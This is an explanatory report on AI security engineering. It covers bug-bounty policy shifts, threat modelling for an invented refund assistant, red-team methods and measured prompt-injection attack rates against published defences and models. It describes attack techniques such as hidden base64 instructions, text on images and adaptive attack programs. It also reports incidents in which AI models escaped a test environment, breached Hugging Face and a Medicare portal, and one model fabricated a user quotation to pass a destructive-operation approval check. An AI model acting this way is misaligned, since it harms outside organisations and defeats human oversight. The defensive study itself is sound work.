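GitHub introduced a similar requirement in May 2026. A report must now include a working demonstration of what an attacker could achieve, not just a description of what might happen. GitHub welcomes AI use as long as the researcher has checked the result. It also now sends GitHub merchandise instead of money for reports that lead to a minor improvement but show no significant security impact. GitHub's queue was still growing two months later, which is discouraging, but two months is too short to tell whether the changes work.

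In the same announcement, GitHub said prompt injection through content "the user chose to feed to an AI tool" is generally the user's responsibility. This could exclude many reports about AI services, even those with good proof. As with Workspace Trust, the rule relies on users to judge code they may be examining to find out whether it is safe.

Microsoft began grading reports as Complete or Not Complete on 20 October 2026. A complete report must include a minimal, reliable demonstration, an analysis of the cause as far as possible, and the conditions an attacker needs (Microsoft, 2026). Staff grade the researcher's first submission, and a complete report can earn more. The rule is too new to have shown results. It may be harder to meet for AI flaws, since even a careful researcher can't always make an attack on a model work reliably.

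Stricter rules can also add to conflicts with skilled researchers. eSecurity Planet reports that a bug hunter known as Nightmare Eclipse published working exploits for unpatched flaws after accusing Microsoft of mishandling reports and withholding payments.

### Pauses at curl and Google

curl closed its reporting form for the whole of July 2026. In the announcement, Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, said that the maintainers needed rest after about four months of heavy pressure. Customers with paid support contracts could still get help. Anyone else with an urgent report had to wait until 3 August.

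The pause worked well for the maintainers. Stenberg (2026) reports in *What the bliss taught us* that they felt relieved within days and had time to review new features and improve the documentation. As far as he remembered, only one person sent a vulnerability report to his private address. Because of the CVE Program's 72-hour rule, Stenberg had suggested that curl's supervising body could assign a CVE number in an emergency, but it never needed to. He did not yet know whether attackers had gained anything from the delay. Tong's September report shows the danger, because it would have had to wait if it had arrived in July.

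The number of reports did not fall after the break. By October, the main maintainers were again close to their limit, and curl changed its rules once more. Since 26 October, researchers have had to report low- or medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub, while more serious ones stay private until the team has fixed them. Over 90% of recent submissions had turned out to be below high severity.

Stenberg admits that this gives attackers a little longer to exploit the minor flaws, but he hopes outsiders will help assess the reports and check the fixes. People with AI tools already search each new curl fix for mistakes as soon as the project announces it, and under the new rules they can do so before the release.

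Google has paused only part of its open-source bug bounty. Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, explains that the company still accepts reports about the supply chain, such as insecure settings in its code repositories, and will process anything researchers submitted before October. Google expects to give an update in the first quarter of 2027.

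Google runs a separate bounty programme for its AI products and directs researchers there if a flaw in one of its open-source projects is closely linked to an AI product. Its announcement encouraged researchers to submit to its other bounties during the pause. The AI programme therefore appears to have stayed open, so someone who finds a way to steal email through Gemini can presumably still report it for a reward.

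### GitHub's two tiers

GitHub's split into a public and a private programme took effect on 27 July 2026. GitHub (2026) now pays a fixed amount for each severity level:

| Severity | Public programme | Invite-only programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) reports that GitHub cut its public rewards by at least half at every level. A critical flaw previously earned $20,000 to $30,000 or more in the public programme.

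To qualify for the private programme, a researcher must have found one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity flaws. Newcomers without a good enough record on HackerOne can make up to four submissions while they establish one. A newcomer whose four submissions all report valid medium-severity flaws would earn $8,000 and qualify for the private programme, where four more such flaws would earn $30,000.

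This system gives people a reason to avoid sending careless reports, because each one uses up one of their limited submissions. It should also save GitHub time, since staff can use researchers' records to decide which reports to look at first. But a critical flaw found by a newcomer is as dangerous as one found by an established researcher, and it now earns at most half as much as it could have before, unless GitHub adds a discretionary bonus. People could also open new accounts to get more submissions, the same problem that made curl's bans ineffective. GitHub has not published figures showing whether the queue has become shorter.

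### Automated triage and changes in pay

AI could make bug reports easier to check as well as easier to write. OpenAI's Defense Factory uses models to find and reproduce flaws and to test fixes. Ticong (2026) reports in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* that OpenAI also announced a security sprint in November 2026, in which outside researchers will take part in AI-powered testing.

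Reproducing a flaw suits automation because the result is often easy to verify. For example, a tool can check whether an attack opened a protected file. Deciding whether the result matters is harder. Three of the five vulnerabilities in the Mythos report on curl concerned documented behaviour, so a tool that only tried to reproduce them might have confirmed all three. MDASH and PageBreak show that AI can help a company find flaws, but not how well it can sort thousands of reports from strangers.

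Companies are also changing what they pay. OpenAI raised its security rewards in November, while Google cut some rewards for flaws in the Chrome browser, in some cases to a tenth of the old amount. SecurityWeek reports that Google is also phasing out certain bonuses after a surge in AI-driven submissions. A complete chain of attacks on Chrome can still earn $250,000, and Google expects its total payments in 2026 to exceed the previous year's record.

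These changes make sense if AI has made some flaws much easier to find than others. A company then has little reason to pay thousands of dollars for a flaw its own tools would soon find, and more reason to reward attacks that still take a person weeks of work. But the tools keep improving, so companies may have to revise these prices often. There is no public evidence yet that either OpenAI's increase or Google's cuts have led to better reports.

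## What does an AI security engineer do?

An AI security engineer works out how an AI product could cause harm, gets its developers to limit that harm before launch, and deals with whatever still goes wrong afterwards. An invented example covers most of this work. An online shop wants an assistant that reads customers' emails, answers them and issues refunds, using a model that an AI company provides over the internet. The shop receives 1,000 emails a day, 200 of which ask for a refund. The steps in the example follow published guidance, most of it from Microsoft.

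### Listing the models, data and tools

The engineer starts with an inventory of models, data and tools. This can be hard in a large company where many teams add AI features, and Microsoft sells software that searches for a company's AI agents, models and plugins. The shop has only one model. The data are emails with their attachments, order records and the refund policy. The assistant has three tools, which look up an order, send a reply and issue a refund.

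The engineer then draws a data-flow diagram, which shows where each piece of text comes from and what it can influence:

```
Outsiders write:
  emails, attachments --+
  delivery notes -------+                            +--> reply
                        +--> prompt --> model --> checks
The shop writes:        |                            +--> refund
  system prompt --------+
  refund policy --------+
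```

The delivery notes are easy to miss because they are part of the shop's own order records. But customers type them in at the checkout ("leave it with the neighbour"), so an attacker can put instructions there weeks before sending an email.

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, a guide from February 2026, recommends treating every point where outside data can influence a prompt, a memory or an action as high-risk by default. Because design documents tend to simplify the system, it also tells teams to study how the system really works, which means the engineer checks those documents against the code.

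### The threat model

A threat model sets out what could go wrong with a system, how bad it would be and what the company will do about it. Microsoft advises starting with the things that need protection, not with known attacks. The shop needs to protect its money and its customers' personal data. It also needs customers to be able to rely on what the assistant tells them, a need that a team thinking only about break-ins might miss.

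The engineer next agrees with the shop's managers on a few things that the assistant must never do, such as paying money to a card that did not pay for the order. Then comes a list of abuse cases, each a short story about how harm could happen:

1. A customer hides instructions in an email to get a refund that the shop does not owe.
2. An email makes the assistant reveal another customer's order.
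3. Someone who has broken into a customer's mailbox asks for a refund to a different card.
4. An honest customer complains, and the assistant's reply promises money that the policy does not allow.
5. The refund service is slow to respond, so the assistant sends the same request again and the shop pays twice.

The last two involve no attacker. Microsoft wants threat models to include such accidents, along with cases where people trust a wrong answer because nothing in the product helps them notice the error.

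Microsoft recommends ranking the risks of very large AI products by impact alone and using likelihood to choose the response. A person can review rare, severe failures, while frequent ones need automatic controls. Security teams have usually ranked risks by multiplying impact by likelihood, but Microsoft argues that this fails at a scale where something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day.

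The argument from scale is weak for a shop with 1,000 emails a day, which would see a one-in-a-million failure about once in three years. But low likelihoods are unreliable at a company of any size, because an attacker who finds an email that works will send it again. The failure rate on ordinary mail is therefore a poor guide to the rate under attack. I think likelihood should still play some part in the ranking, since a small team that considers only impact could spend months on disasters that nobody has a way to cause.

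### Checking the suppliers

The shop depends on other companies for the model and for much of the software around it. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote questions for Microsoft's security reviews that still work well here. The questions cover how a company verifies that its suppliers are trustworthy, how it would notice tampered training data, and whether it can quickly revoke misused access. Marshall and colleagues also suggest collecting news stories about attacks on similar products.

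In 2019 they considered data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning. The shop doesn't train a model, so it can do little about poisoning except ask the supplier. It matters more to the shop whether the supplier keeps the customers' emails and for how long, whether it accepts reports of flaws, and whether it will give notice before replacing the model. A new model can behave differently in every test that the old one passed.

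The engineer records the answers on a supplier sheet and notes beside each bad one what the shop will do about it. For example, if the supplier will not announce changes to the model, the shop will rerun its tests every week.

Ordinary software belongs on the sheet too. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI video-processing service that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. An attacker could upload a specially made file and make the server send requests to Microsoft's internal systems. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access. The shop's equivalent might be the program that opens email attachments.

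### Turning abuse cases into requirements

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend assuming that a model given untrusted input can produce any output. For each tool the model can call, the engineer therefore asks what would happen if an attacker wrote the call. If the result would be unacceptable, ordinary code has to prevent it.

| Abuse case | Requirement | Test before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Refund that the shop does not owe | The refund service checks the order and the return, and a person approves anything over $50 | The service rejects every invalid request, even when testers bypass the model |
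| Another customer's order | The lookup tool finds only orders placed from the sender's verified address | Every lookup of someone else's order fails |
| Refund to a different card | Money goes back only to the card that paid | The service rejects any request that names a card |
| Promise against the policy | Staff review replies that mention money but have no matching refund | At most 5 wrong promises in 500 ordinary emails |
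| Double payment | The service pays for each item once | A repeated request pays nothing |

Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* lists the drawbacks of these controls as slower responses, more development work and time spent on approvals. If 30 refunds a day exceed $50 and each takes two minutes to check, the shop needs an hour of staff time a day. Lowering the limit to $10 might increase that to most of a working day, and tired staff would start approving everything.

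The table leaves one gap. When a customer says that a cheap item arrived broken, the shop does not ask for it back, so the refund service has nothing to check and the decision depends only on the model. The shop normally pays about $400 a day on such claims. The engineer limits these refunds to $600 a day, after which staff decide. An attacker with full control of the model can then take at most $600 a day this way, and the managers can decide whether to accept that risk.

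### How a red team tests an AI product

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, mainly to look for traditional security flaws and ways to fool classifiers. By October 2024, the team had completed over 80 operations on more than 100 generative AI products. Bullwinkel and colleagues based their report on those operations.

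They recommend choosing the harm first, then working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. The choice of attacks also depends on what the system can do. Large models can often read base64, an encoding that makes text look like random characters, so an attacker can hide instructions in it. A small model may not be able to read it, in which case testing for this attack would waste time.

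The team found that simple attacks often worked as well as mathematical ones that require access to the model's internals, and that the most effective attacks combined several weaknesses. In one operation, the testers used prompt injections in a language with little training data to learn the names of a system's internal functions. They then used an indirect injection to make the system write a script that called those functions. They ran the script and obtained users' private data, exposing a flaw they could not have found by testing the model alone.

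In another operation, a model that accepts images usually refused harmful requests in text but often complied when the same kind of request appeared as writing on a picture. The shop's testers should try this, since customers send photos of broken goods. If it works, they can record it under the headings that Microsoft's team uses:

| Heading | Entry for the shop |
|---|---|
| System | The whole assistant, with its tools and refund service |
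| Actor | A customer with one genuine order |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Prompt injection through writing on a photo, with the exact files and steps |
| Weakness | The model treats writing on the photo as a note from the shop's staff |
| Impact | A refund of up to $50 for goods that arrived intact |

The actor can also be someone with no bad intentions. Microsoft's team has played users in distress to see how a chatbot responds. It has also asked an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses without specifying gender, generated 50 images for each prompt, and labelled them by hand.

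At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product team develops the fixes. They repeat this cycle because a fix can create a new weakness. The red team uses PyRIT, a free Microsoft program, to send many variations of an attack and score the answers. The team can use one model to score another's answers, which works well for recognising hate speech but less well for medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, where the team relies on human experts.

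Feffer and Sinha (2024) are more sceptical in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They surveyed recent exercises and the research literature and found disagreement about what red-teaming means and what it should cover. They accept that it can be useful, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". They propose a set of questions to guide the planning of a test. For the shop, this means writing down beforehand who will attack, with what access and for how long, what counts as a failure, and who has to repair it. Without that record, someone told that "our red team found nothing serious" can't tell whether the team worked for two months or one afternoon.

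Testing agents has also become dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models and data, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026). The models were taking a test of their maximum hacking ability, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* adds that one of them was an unreleased model that OpenAI had set to refuse fewer hacking requests. The shop's assistant is far less capable, but its testers should still connect it to a fake refund service and a mail server that cannot send messages outside the test environment.

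### Scoring the shop's test

Controls in ordinary code are quick to test because testers can send a forbidden request straight to the refund service and see whether it pays. Claims about broken goods have to be tested repeatedly because the outcome depends on the model, which can respond differently each time.

Suppose the testers write 40 dishonest emails and test each one 25 times, for a total of 1,000 runs. They count an attack as successful if the fake refund service receives a request to pay, so nobody has to interpret the assistant's reply. The attacks succeed in 12 runs, or 1.2%.

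This average could be badly misleading. The 12 successes might come from 12 different emails that each worked once in 25 runs, or they might all come from one email that worked 48% of the time. In that second case, a real attacker would send only the email that worked. The pass criterion should therefore apply to the best attack, not the average. The engineer might require that no email succeed more than once in its 25 runs.

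An attack email that fails in all 25 runs could still succeed 11% of the time, so the daily limit has to stay in place after the assistant passes. The testers also run 500 ordinary emails, because an assistant that refuses every refund would pass all the attack tests but be useless.

The engineer keeps the whole test set for later versions. Benchmarks, or fixed public test sets, are less suitable here. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider them useful for comparing models, but a benchmark can only measure harms that someone has already defined, and no public benchmark covers this shop's refund policy.

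### Launch and monitoring

GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports the Australian Signals Directorate's advice to give agents more autonomy only as confidence in them grows. The advice is about agents that defend networks, but it also suits the shop. For two weeks, the assistant only drafts replies and suggests refunds for staff to approve. After that, it can issue refunds of up to $20, and a month later up to $50.

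The engineer also decides what to log. Microsoft recommends recording prompts and context, which tool took which action, and when untrusted data influenced the result. Without these records, the shop would know it had paid a false claim but not which email caused it. The logs contain customers' private messages, so they need access controls and their own deletion date.

Alerts often compare current activity with a normal level. In an example from Microsoft, a user who normally makes 10 requests a day makes 500 in an hour. The shop could set alerts for unusual numbers of refunds per hour, per customer and per delivery address. A new product has no normal level yet, which is another reason for the cautious start. A thief who claims $15 twice a week from different accounts may never trigger an alert, so someone should also read a random sample of refunds every week.

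One of Microsoft's measures of success is that a company discovers misuse mainly through its own logs rather than user complaints, which requires someone to check the logs in time.

### The plan for switching the assistant off

Before launch, the engineer writes a plan for stopping the assistant in stages:

1. Revoke the assistant's access to the refund service. It can still answer questions, and staff handle refunds.
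2. Stop it from sending email. It can still write drafts.
3. Disconnect the model, and send all incoming mail to staff.

At each stage, the shop removes a permission instead of adding "do not issue refunds" to the system prompt, which the model might ignore.

The plan names the people who may take each step without asking a manager, including at night. It requires them to save the logs before changing anything, and lists phone numbers for the model's supplier, the payment company and the shop's lawyer. The engineer then rehearses the plan and may find, for instance, that the refund service shares its login with the shop's website, so revoking that login would stop all sales.

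### The breach of the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance, Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in parliament.

OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a Medicare statistics portal, where it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed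 patients' records or personal information.

The flaw in the portal was an ordinary software flaw, and nobody had told the agent to attack anything. Most of the delay came afterwards:

| Dates in 2026 | What happened | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | OpenAI did not notice the breach, then recorded it during a review of past runs | Up to 54 days |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI knew but did not tell Services Australia | At least 29 days |
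| 10 to 11 September | OpenAI's email went unnoticed in an inbox for tips from the public | Almost 36 hours |
| 11 to 15 September | Services Australia checked the report and confirmed the flaw | 4 days |

The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 23 September.

OpenAI found the breach by going through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so it evidently had the necessary records, but it lacked a timely alert. The failed attempt on the health institute's data was an early warning, and an automatic stop at that point might have prevented the breach. An engineer responsible for agents with internet access should treat any attempt to get past another organisation's access controls, even a failed one, as an emergency.

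The 29 days are harder to excuse, because by then OpenAI's security team had documented the incident. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act probably would not have covered this case, but its 24-hour deadline for an early warning would have expired by 13 August. OpenAI also chose a poor channel. It emailed an address for public tips, where staff were used to checking whether reported flaws were real, and described a break-in that had already happened as a "security vulnerability". It should have phoned the agency's head of security.

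Services Australia could have done better too. It checked the inbox once a day, and its staff began validating the report only after a weekend. A company that invites reports from outsiders needs someone to look for signs of an actual breach as soon as a message arrives.

OpenAI apologised for both the access and the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later described new internal measures to a parliamentary committee. For the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI published a 38-page technical report and worked with the security company CrowdStrike and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. A report like this lets other engineers compare their own controls with the ones that failed.

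The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reviewed the Medicare case in its *Rapid review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. The review calls the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also criticises the government, whose procedures were well designed for malicious attacks but not for a new kind of incident like this one. Officials did not consider the wider consequences early on because they were unsure how novel the case was. The review recommends that the government consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within a fixed time. On 10 November, Albanese announced plans for compulsory breach reports, independent checks of the most advanced models and a new regulator, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

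The shop can use the same lessons on a smaller scale. Its plan should specify who contacts an outside victim, by phone as well as email, and within how many hours. It should also cover harm the assistant causes without any attacker, since staff might otherwise file a mistaken refund as a customer service problem and never tell the engineer.

### What carries over from ordinary application security

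Most of the requirements for the shop's assistant are standard for any refund system, including checking who owns an order, limiting payments, updating old software and rehearsing an emergency. Microsoft has therefore extended its existing rules for secure software development instead of replacing them. Technology Record's *Microsoft’s expanded SDL aims to advance ‘trustworthy AI’ as threats evolve* lists additions including threat modelling for AI, better monitoring of AI systems' behaviour and protection of their memory.

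The biggest change from conventional security work is that any text the model reads may act as an instruction, so the engineer has to trace where sentences come from, as well as files and commands. Test results are often rates, so interpreting them takes some statistics. Some harms, such as a false promise to a customer, involve no break-in.

Correcting ordinary code can usually remove a flaw, while retraining a model only makes attacks succeed less often. Microsoft's guide overstates this difference when it says that traditional threat modelling assumes a company can remove risks completely. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite the old security maxim that no system is completely foolproof, and describe the usual goal as making an attack cost more than it earns.

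The work also requires knowledge of both security engineering and data science. In 2019, Marshall and colleagues wrote that the skills of security engineers and data scientists typically did not overlap. They intended their questions to help the two groups talk without either having to learn the other's job. Employers now often want one person who knows some of both fields.

### What employers ask for

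Amazon's *Security Engineer, Artificial General Intelligence* posting, online in October 2025, is for a security team inside the organisation that develops the company's models. Its *AI Security Engineer, AppSec AI* posting, from early 2025, covers the applications that customers use. That engineer reviews code, builds frameworks and works with software developers, much as any application security engineer does.

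Security companies want more research from their engineers. *Senior Security Engineer, Agentic AI* (2026) is a remote job at Trail of Bits, a firm that tests other companies' systems, and pays $100,000 to $200,000. The duties include reviewing clients' code, building threat models and inventing new prompt injections. Trail of Bits is particularly interested in attacks that arrive through a tool's output, develop over several turns of a conversation, or spread from one agent to another. It expects the engineer to produce reusable collections of attacks, along with defences against them. Menlo Security's *Senior AI Security Engineer* focuses more narrowly on protecting agents that browse untrusted websites.

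Two listings on the job board isecjobs come closest to the work on the shop's assistant. The *Senior AI Security Engineer*, paid $94,000 to $151,000, builds guardrails, sets up logs and alerts, runs red-team exercises, and examines which tools an agent can use and in what order. The engineer also advises managers on regulation and should know the OWASP list for language models. The *AI Security Engineer* also leads the response to incidents and secures the systems that train models. The listed skills for this job include Python, cloud security and access management, which are common in security jobs. They also include differential privacy, a mathematical method for limiting what a model reveals about any one person in its training data.

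The recruitment firm Morgan Philips' *AI Security Engineer* describes a similar role, covering application security, data security, attacks on machine learning and controls for responsible AI, and gives "AI Trust & Safety Engineer" as an alternative title. Two jobs with the same title can involve very different work, so applicants have to read the duties closely. The two pay ranges overlap between $100,000 and $151,000, but two advertisements are too few to establish a market rate.

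## Which protections do companies put around AI products, and how well do they hold?

A company can protect an AI product by making attacks less likely to succeed, or by making some results impossible whatever the model generates. A filter that catches most hostile emails makes an attack less likely to succeed, but an attacker can keep trying new emails until one gets through. A mail server that delivers only to addresses inside the company prevents the model from sending anything to an outsider, even if an attacker controls the model completely. The server restricts users more than the filter does, because an assistant behind it can't write to customers.

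### Filters on inputs and outputs

A filter, or guardrail, checks text before it reaches the model or before the model's output takes effect. Many filters are language models trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. Microsoft had one in place when Aim Labs tested EchoLeak. Sellers often claim their filters catch 95% of attacks, but an attacker only needs to find one that falls in the other 5%, and Willison considers 95% a failing grade in web security.

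The percentage also depends on which attacks the seller tried. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had let almost nothing through in their developers' own tests. Those tests mainly used fixed lists of known attacks, or automated attacks not tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks, and one of their methods used a program that wrote candidate attacks, scored how close each came to working, and rewrote the best ones. More than 500 people also tried to break the defences in an online competition.

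| Defence | How it is supposed to work | Success rate of the adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | The prompt marks the trusted text, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Developers train the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate filter looks for injections | Over 90% |
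| PIGuard | A separate filter looks for injections | 71% |
| MELON | The model runs again without the user's request, and a repeated tool call points to an injection | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the attacks on a standard fixed list, and MetaSecAlign had let through 2%. The filters failed partly because many of the successful attacks read like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also block many real notes.

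Nasr and colleagues tested the filters under conditions that favoured the attacker. They assumed plenty of computing power, and their program could see how confident each filter was that a text was hostile. The experiment shows that someone with enough resources can get past these defences, but it doesn't measure how many everyday attacks the defences stop. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

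A filter can also be ordinary code. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from models in nine setups, changing its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used the application's code to check each reply before delivery, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is easiest to write when the company knows the exact text to look for, such as a password. It would be much more likely to miss a confidential plan that the model had reworded.

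The main drawback of filters is refused or downgraded work. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards against misuse detect a risky topic, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that this happens in under 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledges that the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests. The next version allowed a more direct measurement, because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. The blogger paddo points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that safeguards against hacking lowered Fable 5.1's score on the Terminal-Bench benchmark by 5.1 points, on tasks unrelated to hacking.

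### Training the model to rank instructions

Training changes the model itself, so it protects every product built on that model and need not add any delay. But some attacks still work afterwards, as they did after OpenAI trained GPT-5 Mini, and the rise in the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign from 2% to 96% shows how well a determined attacker can find them. Nasr and colleagues compare this to earlier work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also gave little protection against new ones. Training image classifiers worked better when developers kept generating new attacks during training, but only against the kinds of attack they had generated.

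A model that treats outside text as untrusted may also ignore instructions the user wants it to follow. For example, a user who asks an assistant to "do the three things in Priya's email" is deliberately giving that email some authority.

### Success per attempt and success after many attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In each of the 41 scenarios, the participant controlled part of something the agent would read, such as an email or a file in a software project. To win, participants usually had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply. They could see the conversation beforehand and knew which action to aim for, so their task was easier than it would be for most criminals.

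The participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady pace, so the participants weren't running out of attacks that worked. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all of them.

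A model's resistance to attack depended more on who made it than on how capable it was. Resistance correlated only weakly with scores on a hard science test, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, also worked 44 to 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the attacks that worked on the weak model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who can break Opus 4.5 therefore has a good chance against products built on competing models.

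Gray Swan, which ran the competition, turns successful attacks into a benchmark. In September 2026, Anthropic published results from this benchmark in the system card for Fable 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1, and the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 1.0%. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 0.4% and 4.8%. The most resistant model from another vendor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

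Such scores go out of date quickly. Earlier in 2026, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for the same Opus 5. Gray Swan then added new scenarios and hundreds of new attacks, and within months the model looked less than half as resistant. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Gray Swan also ran the later test with more of the models' safeguards switched on.

The hardest test in the system card used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves with practice. Shade tried to hijack coding agents in 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. An older version of Shade succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts against Fable 5.1, and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, it would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in all 40, so some scenarios were much more vulnerable than others.

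Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer. The results below are for models that reason before answering. The "probes" are Anthropic's checks that examine tool results before the model acts on them.

| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
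| Fable 5 | 86.9% | 40 of 40 | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

The probes reduced successful attempts against Opus 5 by about four fifths, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in just as many scenarios. They would help against an attacker who can try only once or twice, but would do little against one who can try 200 times unnoticed. Anthropic calls the evaluation a stress test because Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios and real attackers rarely get so much practice on their exact target.

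One safeguard also weakened another, because Fable 5.1's filter against hacking handed about 64% of the requests in this test to the older Opus 4.8, where all the successful attacks happened. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. However, the filter may have removed the most dangerous requests first, so Fable 5.1 might have done worse if it had answered them all. In other tests, a few attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 directly, so paddo's summary that every successful break ran on the fallback model is too broad.

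Anthropic's best results come from agents that use a web browser. Testers made ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios, and 29 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 without extra safeguards. None succeeded with "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. But the testers had developed these attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and had not adapted them to auto mode. Nasr and colleagues' experiment gives reason to doubt a zero obtained this way, and Anthropic gives a similar warning about fixed lists of attacks in the same document.

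People remain better than programs at finding new attacks. On a subset of Nasr and colleagues' tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. Anthropic also found that people did better than programs at attacking its browser agent in tests.

In August 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". The 2026 tests are consistent with this, since every model in the table still failed in most scenarios with its probes on. But they also show that an attacker who gets only a few tries now has a poor chance against the best models. Newer models may do a little better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, although Opus 5.5 refused openly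 malicious requests less often than the other models tested.

### Permissions and separate identities

If a persistent attacker will sometimes succeed, the damage depends on what the agent can do. Under least privilege, a calendar assistant can read and change calendars but can't open the payroll folder.

Many agents log in as the user. This lets the agent do everything the user can, and a service such as a calendar can't distinguish meetings the agent deleted from those the user deleted. If the agent has its own identity, the company can give it fewer permissions, find its actions in the logs and revoke its access without locking out the user.

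A separate identity causes a different problem when many people share the agent. If the assistant's account can read every calendar in the company, an intern could ask it what the director is doing on Friday. The assistant's login is valid, so the calendar service would return the director's schedule. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take, so security teams must also verify whom it is acting for. In this example, the service should allow only what both the assistant and the intern are permitted to do.

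Permissions can't prevent the misuse of access that the agent needs. EchoLeak, for example, exposed only data that the employee was allowed to read. Permissions also take work to maintain, because someone has to decide what each agent needs, and a task may fail halfway if the agent has too few permissions.

### Human approval

Many products ask for the user's approval before an agent sends a message, spends money or runs a command. This stops a harmful action only if the request is accurate and the user reads it carefully. Meta recommends approvals for risky agents but cautions that users may confirm a warning without reading it.

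To be accurate, an approval request has to come from ordinary code, because a hijacked model may describe its action misleadingly. In the competition, the model's reply often gave the user no sign that an attack had succeeded. An approval box should show the real recipient and the full text of the message, taken from the tool call, instead of the model's summary.

Approval must also come from the user. While monitoring its staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case in which a check required the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation. The model made up a quotation from the user, and the check accepted it. Such behaviour appeared in less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and no attacker was involved. A button that only a person can press would have prevented the false approval.

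Requiring human approval slows an agent down and prevents it from working unattended. Anthropic has made auto mode the default in Claude Code, so a classifier now makes many approval decisions. The classifier is faster than a person, who may not be paying attention anyway, but an attacker may be able to fool it.

### Sandboxes and limits on outward connections

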